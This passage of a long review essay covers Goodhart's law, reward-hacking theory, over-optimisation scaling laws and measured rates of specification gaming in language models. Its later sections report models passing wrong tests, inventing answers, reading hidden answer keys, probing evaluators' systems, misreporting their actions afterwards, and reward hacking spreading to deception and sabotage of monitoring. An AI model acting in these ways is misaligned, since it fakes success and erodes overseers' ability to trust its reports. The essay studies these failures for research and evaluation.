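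Another, more practical problem is that the formula requires the distance to the best solution. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) could use it because researchers already knew some of the best solutions. The formula is much less helpful on a new problem, where a designer would most like a forecast.

The Andrews–Curtis conjecture, an open question about groups, leads to a search for a sequence of permitted moves that turns a complicated description of the trivial group into the simplest one. Success is precisely defined and easy for a program to check, but it is hard to measure how close a failed sequence came. *Distance Metric Ensemble Learning and the Andrews-Curtis Conjecture* (2016) reports that no known score guides the search efficiently, and that the scores in past studies correlated poorly with the true distance to the target. It proposes learning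 substitute distances from the problem itself.

A measure that guides a search well on one problem may not do so on another. In *Evolving Dynamic Fitness Measures for Genetic Programming*, Ragalo (2018) compared measures on formula fitting, classification, logic functions and path-finding, and concluded that none is best for every problem. The no-free-lunch theorem predicts this over all possible problems, but Ragalo found it on problems that researchers use.

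Ragalo then had a second search choose which measure, or mixture of measures, to use in each generation. This beat ordinary genetic programming. The successful choices encouraged exploration early in a run and refinement later. Choices found on simple problems also worked on harder ones, but Ragalo left to future work the question of how to tell in advance which simple problem resembles a given hard one.

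## What optimisation does to an imperfect score

A score can agree well with the intended goal and guide a search smoothly, yet still overrate the winning candidate. The search keeps the candidate with the highest score, and candidates reach the top partly because they are good and partly because the score overestimates them.

To see how large this effect is, let each candidate's score be its true value plus an error,

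S = V + E,

where V and E are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and true value is then 0.71. Here are the averages when a search draws candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Candidates tried | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
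| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

On average, half of the winner's score is error. V and E have the same distribution, so a high total gives no clue about which of them contributed more. For normal distributions with mean zero and any spread, the formula is

E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

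If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the winning score is true value. The best of 100 then scores 5.6 but has a true value of 1.1.

From the second row on, the winner is worth less than its score, but trying more candidates still helps. A designer who knows how large the errors are can shrink every score by the right fraction, which corrects the estimate of the winner's value without changing which candidate wins. A long search can be worse than a short one only if the proxy fails in some other way.

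### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who stated the original version in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail once it becomes a target:

- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for its errors, as in the table above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone.
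- Extremal: the proxy and the goal are related differently at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings go with more damage than the ordinary ones would suggest.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters the grades in the register has not taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the proxy. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

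Regressional and extremal failures require only selection, so they can occur in any search. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the range where anyone has checked the proxy.

### Errors with heavy tails

If a scorer's errors are normally distributed, huge errors are practically impossible. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million candidates. Many scorers make large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts. A buggy simulator, for example, might score nearly every candidate to within a point of its true value and give one candidate a score of a million.

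Now suppose the true values are still normal, but the error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². More than half of the errors are below 1.5, but one in 100 is above 10 and one in 10,000 is above 100. On average, the top scorer among 100 candidates scores about 18 and has a true value of about 0.3. The top scorer among 10,000 scores about 177 and has a true value of about 0.03, barely more than a candidate picked at random. The top scorer is nearly always the candidate with the largest error, and the error is unrelated to the candidate's quality.

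Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They assume that true value and error are independent, that error has a heavy tail (roughly, extreme errors become rare more slowly than exponentially), and that true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the designer raises the score a candidate must reach, the average true value of the accepted candidates then approaches the average over all candidates. If extreme errors instead become rare faster than exponentially, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted candidates grows without limit.

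Selecting for higher scores can even lower true value. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the score's error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the true value, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scores. In the example, a candidate scoring 10 has an average true value of about 0.3, and a candidate scoring 100 about 0.03.

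Kwa and colleagues also used two reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors without proving them, and a sample of that size gives little information about one-in-a-billion texts. The guarantee for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

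### Proxies that no search can exploit

A designer might hope for a proxy that stays safe however hard a search pushes on it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the average total rewards that a policy collects under each function. In other words, a change that improves the proxy can make things worse by the true reward.

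Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that gives points only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, because the owner likes a plan that scores higher on this proxy at least as much as one that scores lower.

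But this safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies under the second proxy:

- Clean only the attic. The proxy pays 1 point, and the result is worth 1 to the owner.
- Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy pays 0.9 on average, and the result is worth 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same total reward. The theorem covers Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions.

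The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F^π(s, a),

where F^π(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. If the two rewards order policies differently, some small shift in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Random policies leave room for small shifts in every direction. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets still leave that room.

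The outlook is better if the search can choose only from a finite list of policies, because every reward then forms an unhackable pair with some reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. This requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on a single line, which is the corrected condition given in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

Under these theorems, any reversal makes a proxy hackable, however slight it is and however unlikely a search is to find it. A dishwashing reward is hackable because it would give a low score to an agent that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes, but nobody expects training to produce such an agent. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Their result means that almost no practical proxy can be certified as completely safe, but it doesn't show how much damage to expect.

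### Goals with parts missing

How much damage optimisation does depends partly on what the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. The designer values all of them, but the proxy includes only some. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.

They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its overall value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts from the first row of this table:

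| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The overall value rises at first, because revenue and engagement had been short of resources, and then falls below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a decline like this is unavoidable under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure. Second, at least one attribute missing from the score must be able to fall far enough. However low a level of overall value is chosen, full optimisation will end below it if that attribute's minimum is low enough, whatever the search method.

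The result depends on competition for resources. If diversity took up no resources, a search for revenue would create no pressure to remove it. The theorem also assumes that the search runs to its limit, and many searches stop earlier. These assumptions are not far-fetched, though, for a recommender that a company tunes for years against the same engagement figures.

The paper offers two remedies. The first is for the search to hold constant the attributes missing from the proxy. Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but the designer must protect attributes she may never have thought to list. The second is for her to keep changing the proxy so that it always contains the attributes where extra resources do the most good. In the table, those are revenue and engagement until the middle row, where all four attributes are equal and she should stop. This works only if the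 search doesn't waste resources, moves slowly compared with her updates and doesn't prevent her from making them. If she can't assume the search avoids waste, switching the system off at once gives the best worst-case guarantee.

### Measuring over-optimisation

The theorems predict that true value will rise and then fall, but not where it will peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the peak for language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

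They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning trains the model itself. As a measure of optimisation pressure they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀,

KL = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers y. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the best of 100 answers is at d = 1.9 and the best of 60,000 at d = 3.2. The gold score, measured from its starting level, followed

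- d(α − βd) for best-of-n;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here, α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger β makes the decline start earlier. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance.

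Normal errors alone cannot produce the fall, as the first table showed. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still gives essentially this explanation, that strong optimisation leads to outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data.

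*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves for methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and d(α − β log d) fitted the results with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons to ask how the peak depends on the amount of data. They treat the problem as picking from normally distributed true values with the help of M comparisons, and prove that

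average gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the designer allows, σ is the spread of the true values, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence therefore raises this ceiling only until K reaches roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Extra data also helps very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

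In the experiments, the peak gain followed √(log M) closely, though for the smallest proxy model log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues did not test the law with human judges or by training a policy. Gao's experiments also had no human judges, so neither study covers the gap between the labels people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately and that the curves may break down for models that can. (Language-model agents have since provided many recorded cases.)

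One remedy is to retrain the scorer on fresh judgements during the search. Split the distance d into k equal stages with a new proxy for each, and assume that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. The total gain for reinforcement learning is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than with a single proxy. Gao and colleagues present this as a calculation under simplifying assumptions, not a measurement, and it must fail for very large k. (Verifiers can also change during training, which raises problems of its own.)

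### Sudden changes of behaviour

Smooth curves let a designer forecast the peak and stop optimising there. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases in which this would fail. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, managing an epidemic, dosing insulin and playing an Atari game. Then they trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew, and in four of those five, the agents' behaviour also changed abruptly as the reward fell.

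In one traffic task, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller agents let a car merge from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped the car on the ramp permanently, which raised the average speed. For example, if the car merges, all 20 cars might travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp, the other 19 might travel at 30, raising the average to 28.5 even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

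In most of the tasks, proxy and true reward were strongly correlated, so a check on ordinary behaviour would not have revealed the problem. But greater ability did not always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents also earned a higher true reward because they survived long enough to pass more checkpoints.

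Pan and colleagues built the proxies to be flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. But they compared only two sizes, and in a traffic simulation a larger agent can discover a strategy that smaller ones never tried.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

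Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses this as a warning sign: reward hacking tends to involve behaviour that is very rare under a trusted base policy. The paper assumes that the proxy has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters, and counts it as hacking if optimisation leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This is a milder standard than Skalse's, and it allows a guarantee. With gains over the base policy measured in standard deviations,

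true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Suppose the base policy produces some behaviour 1% of the time. If the new policy raises this to 10% and keeps all other behaviours in the same proportions to each other, χ² is 0.8; at 50% it is 24. With r = 0.8, the formula subtracts about 0.5 standard deviations in the first case and 3 in the second, and it guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain is larger than that.

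A search can maximise the proxy minus a penalty for this divergence. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on the method, gives the penalty's strength as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. A weaker correlation r therefore requires a stronger penalty. But somebody must estimate r, and the method guarantees only an improvement over the base policy. If the base policy drives dangerously, the improved policy may still do so.

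Language-model training commonly penalises KL divergence instead, and heavy-tailed errors can defeat this penalty. Return to the example in which an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and compare two policies:

1. The first produces answers with errors above 1,000 in 1% of cases, where the base policy produces them once in a million. This adds about 20 points to the average score, at a KL divergence of 0.08.
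2. The second produces answers with errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases, where the base policy produces them once in ten billion. This also adds about 20 points, but the divergence is only 0.0013.

As errors become rarer and larger, a policy can achieve the same gain in score with less and less KL divergence, and none of that gain is true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that this is possible for any heavy-tailed score. The χ² divergence is about 100 for both policies, so a χ² penalty would not shrink in this way. However, the guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* requires scores with a finite standard deviation, which these lack.

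Even without heavy tails, a KL penalty may do little more than end the search early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this could depend on their training settings.

A stricter limit is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 and which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising a reward. It picks at random from the highest-scoring answers, say the top tenth, that the trusted policy would produce. No answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before, so average harm is at most ten times the trusted policy's, however wrong the scores are. But the search is weaker. With the normally distributed errors of the first table, a pick from the top tenth is worth 1.2 on average, compared with 2.7 for the best of 10,000.

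## Recorded cases of specification gaming and how often it happens

Skalse's theorem implies that a search could exploit almost any practical proxy, but it doesn't show how often real searches do. Researchers call it specification gaming when a candidate scores highly on its specification as written but misses the intended goal. When the specification is a reward signal, they also call it reward hacking, and many use the two terms interchangeably.

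For decades the evidence was mostly stories that researchers told one another. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked evolutionary computation mailing lists for such stories, received 90 and published 32. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had a list of about 60 examples, many from reinforcement learning.

### What went wrong in the early cases

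Sometimes the designer left out a constraint. One search for lens systems found a design that performed twice as well as those another method had identified as probably optimal, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick. Nobody had set a maximum thickness because nobody had thought of the possibility. In another case, designers wanted a simulated robot to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues note that a fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, and that designers can easily forget one of these conditions.

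Other searches exploited faulty simulators. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops an aircraft as it lands on a carrier, and nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the calculation overflowed to zero, which the simulator scored as a very gentle landing. In another case, a group of physicists used a search to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

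A human scorer can also make mistakes. In a simulated grasping task, an agent learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the person judging it thought it was holding the object. In a boat-racing game, the designers gave intermediate rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went round and round hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race, much like the circling bicycle.

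Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with frequent mutations, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. His program tested each mutant in an isolated environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the test's inputs, which were always the same. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the organisms evolved to use their speed-up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck. He finally succeeded by comparing each organism's replication rate with its ancestors' rates while it was living in the main environment.

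These stories show that specification gaming happens and that capable people fail to foresee it. We can't use them to estimate how common it is, because researchers sent in only the runs that had surprised them.

### Measured rates in eight settings

To measure how often a model games a specification, researchers have to run it many times on the same task, one where gaming is possible, and count the runs in which it does so. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this in eight settings. It counts an action as gaming if the action scores highly on the evaluation and the model's developers or users did not intend it.

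| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a link for rating the service more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival email assistant more often than one that recommends a different Slack assistant |
| Sales | Reaching a sales quota by recording an invalid sale |
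| Easy coding problems | Passing every test, including one that expects a wrong output |
| Hard coding problems | The same, on harder problems |
| Multiple choice, known score | Picking a wrong answer after learning that the grader will favour it |
| Multiple choice, two actions | Picking a bad action because it earns a high reward |

The models all date from 2025 and came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Each gamed its specification at least occasionally in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

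Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning makes models game more often. They compared four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first one further to reason. The second model gamed more often in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a gaming rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The average rate went up in seven of the eight settings. It roughly quadrupled in the coding settings and rose by 43% in the other settings.

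In all four pairs, the second model had trained on mathematics and coding problems, which may be why coding showed the largest rise. But the second models may have gamed more because they were more willing to, more able to, or both, and the comparison can't be used to separate these explanations. Some of the first models made so little progress in settings such as data entry that they never had a chance to game the task. In the pair with the smallest increase, the first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, and the further training combined reinforcement learning with a second method. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also could not tell whether the models had earned rewards for exploits during training or had picked up a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

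Letting models reason more had a weaker effect. All six models that the group tested at two levels of effort gamed more at the higher level, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model gamed less with more reasoning in at least one setting. The two Claude models gamed the most, or nearly the most, when they did not reason at all.

The group tried two remedies. The first gave the model an alternative to gaming, such as skipping a task it could not do. In data entry, this brought the gaming rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%, but it worked less well on the coding problems. The second told the model not to use the particular exploit under test. Gaming nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell only slightly in coding. This remedy would probably be weaker outside an experiment, because designers can't forbid exploits they haven't foreseen, and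 if they could list every exploit in advance, they could remove them.

### How much the wording matters

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tried several wordings of a single task in June 2025. The task seems to have involved making a model's training run faster. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Wording | Runs with reward hacking |
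|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Request to stick to methods that whoever set the task probably had in mind | 95% |
| Short request not to cheat | 80% |
| Short request not to hack the reward | 70% |
| Explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All of these figures are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs for each wording. If so, the best and worst results are 14 and 19 runs out of 20, and it would be unwise to conclude that the polite request in the second row did harm. None of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour.

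Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found that the wording of a prompt could greatly change how often models gamed coding tests. They altered the tests to contradict the written description of each problem and told the models to follow the description, so any program that passed had broken the instructions. With two loosely worded prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of one set of these impossible problems. A stricter prompt, which told them to stop and explain if a test was inconsistent with the description, reduced GPT-5's rate to 1% and o3's to 33%.

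The effect was much smaller on problems from larger software projects, where a similar change lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting the model hand the problem to a person helped more there, lowering GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Unlike "do not cheat", these instructions gave the model something to do when honest work failed, which is a plausible reason they worked better than METR's.

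### When gaming spoils the measurement

Evaluators want to know how capable a model is, and gaming gets in the way of that too. One of METR's main measures is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same software. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The time horizon then depended on what METR did with those runs:

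- about 11 hours if they count as failures, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discards them, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards those tasks. The first figure puts tasks of this length beyond the model's time horizon, and the other two put them within it. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have done the work honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true. METR also has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

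METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's account before publication, but METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses the cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must break into a simulated system, within set limits, to find a hidden string of characters. A second language model flagged actions in the records that broke those limits. Every model in the analysis attempted such actions some of the time. The measured rates are lower bounds, because the second model can miss cases.

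One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems by running code on an outside internet service. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. Evaluators therefore have to check what a model did to know whether a high score is genuine.

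### Do more capable models game more?

Krakovna and colleagues expected the problem to grow. A very good algorithm, they argued, might find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, and Pan's traffic agents behaved in just this way. For language models the evidence conflicts. Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, sets out the main results:

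- Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, found in 2026 that more capable models generally game more, except for OpenAI's GPT models.
- Zhong and colleagues also found more gaming in more capable models, except within the Claude family, where Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 gamed less than the older Sonnet 3.7.
- *SpecBench*, a 2026 test of coding agents on long tasks, found less gaming in more capable models.

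AISI saw no clear trend in either direction. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports another exception. That model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Suppose a weaker model can honestly solve half of the tasks in an ordinary test and games 60% of the rest, while a stronger model can solve 90% and games 80% of the rest. The weaker model then games 30% of all tasks on the ordinary test, and the stronger one only 8%. If the tasks were all impossible, the weaker model would game 60% of them and the stronger one 80%. Both results would be accurate, but using one to predict the other would be misleading. A 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman, which Rogero also summarises, fits this account, because some models that did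 not game its standard tasks began to do so on harder versions.

The studies also count different things. Cursor attributed 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on one coding benchmark to retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Zhong and colleagues counted violations of a written description. A developer could train a model out of one habit without addressing the other. AISI concludes that the rate depends on capability and on the details of training, including efforts to make models behave as intended. This seems the best explanation for why results vary so much between developers.

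The evidence that exploits have become more elaborate is stronger. Early agents found a bug or a badly chosen reward by chance, and training reinforced whatever had scored well. Rogero's examples from 2026 include models that worked out which benchmark they were being tested on and decoded its answer key. In July, OpenAI's models attacked the AI repository Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. This is a concern for designers even if the rate of gaming stays flat, because one such episode can do more harm than many invented summaries.

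### Are the tests fair?

Some of these models may have been doing only what the instructions seemed to ask. If a prompt states that the grader will give most points for a particular wrong answer, a model might reasonably conclude that the user wants that answer. One of Zhong's loose prompts required models both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, but no program could do both. METR believes that a task's exact wording can influence how often models cheat, and AISI allows that some models may have misunderstood the rules.

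Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues accept that their settings may contain ambiguities they missed, but they point out that in most settings at least one model rarely gamed the task. This shows that a model can read the instructions as intended, but not that every other reading is unreasonable. The customer service and email settings are more convincing, because each compares the same model under the same general instructions in two conditions. A simple misunderstanding about when to share the rating link would not obviously explain why a model withheld it more often from angry customers.

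Ambiguity also cannot explain GPT-5's 54% on the larger software projects, because the instructions told it to follow the description and not to work around the tests. Rogero describes a more direct experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research. The researchers taught o3 what people wanted and what the grading program rewarded, then put the two in conflict. The model strongly tended to do what the grader rewarded, and the tendency grew as training went on.

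The other complaint is that the tests are artificial. Many are, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found few cases of models mentioning that they might be under evaluation, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested commercial coding agents as well as bare models, and observed explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. There is less evidence from ordinary use. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and found that exaggerating success and weakening checks on the work were both common. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. The rates on impossible problems are far higher, but researchers build those problems to provoke gaming, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will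 encounter it.

Whether the model misunderstood unclear instructions matters less to someone writing a scorer, because gaming earns a high score for the wrong result either way. But it matters a great deal for what else the model learns when such behaviour earns a reward.

### Wider effects of learned reward hacking

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack their rewards during training. According to Rogero's summary, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

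A more successful remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. A model that then exploits the score is following its instructions, so the reward no longer reinforces disobedience. The developer can still see where the score can be exploited. Researchers do not fully understand why this works. They later found gaps in it, and MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only alongside other safeguards.

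## Success that can be checked by running a test

The surest way to prevent gaming would be to use a scorer that never accepts a bad candidate. Some problems come close to allowing this, because a program called a verifier can check whether a candidate meets the stated requirement.

The card game Set gives an example. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, on every feature, they are all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be for each number of features. With four features, the largest has 20 cards. With eight, there are 6,561 possible cards, and until 2023 the largest known cap set had 496.

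Checking a proposed cap set is easy. For any two cards, exactly one other card completes a set, so a program can take each pair in the collection and look for that third card. A collection of 512 cards has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in well under a second. But the number of ways to choose 512 cards out of 6,561 has more than 770 digits.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, an LLM-driven evolutionary search built at Google DeepMind. In 2023, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards with eight features, 16 more cards than the previous record.

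A FunSearch user supplies a scoring program and a starting program. For cap sets, the starting program goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a set. FunSearch gives a language model earlier priority rules that did well, and the model writes a new one. The rest of the program stays the same, so a poor rule can produce a small cap set but never an invalid one. The score is the number of cards, so FunSearch can rank a rule that gives 450 cards above one that gives 440, even if neither breaks a record.

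Language models often produce false statements, which makes it hard to use them for verifiable discoveries, so FunSearch uses a scoring program to pick out their best ideas and builds only on those (Google DeepMind, 2023). Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Autonomous Research Agents*, based on this and similar systems, that a machine's discovery is trustworthy when an outside verifier judges it instead of the model itself.

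AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can evolve larger programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the user provides instructions, some starting code and an evaluator that scores new code. AlphaEvolve then runs the same kind of loop as FunSearch, keeping only the best of the correct programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator.

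AlphaEvolve searched for a way to pack 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A verifier has to check that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs of circles overlap. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) report in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* that AlphaEvolve reached a total of 2.6358, compared with 2.6340 for the best human packing.

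Circle packing is unusual because its requirement can be stated in one sentence. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. They had an evaluator a computer could run, but at first they did not know everything it had to check.

### The missing 297 transactions

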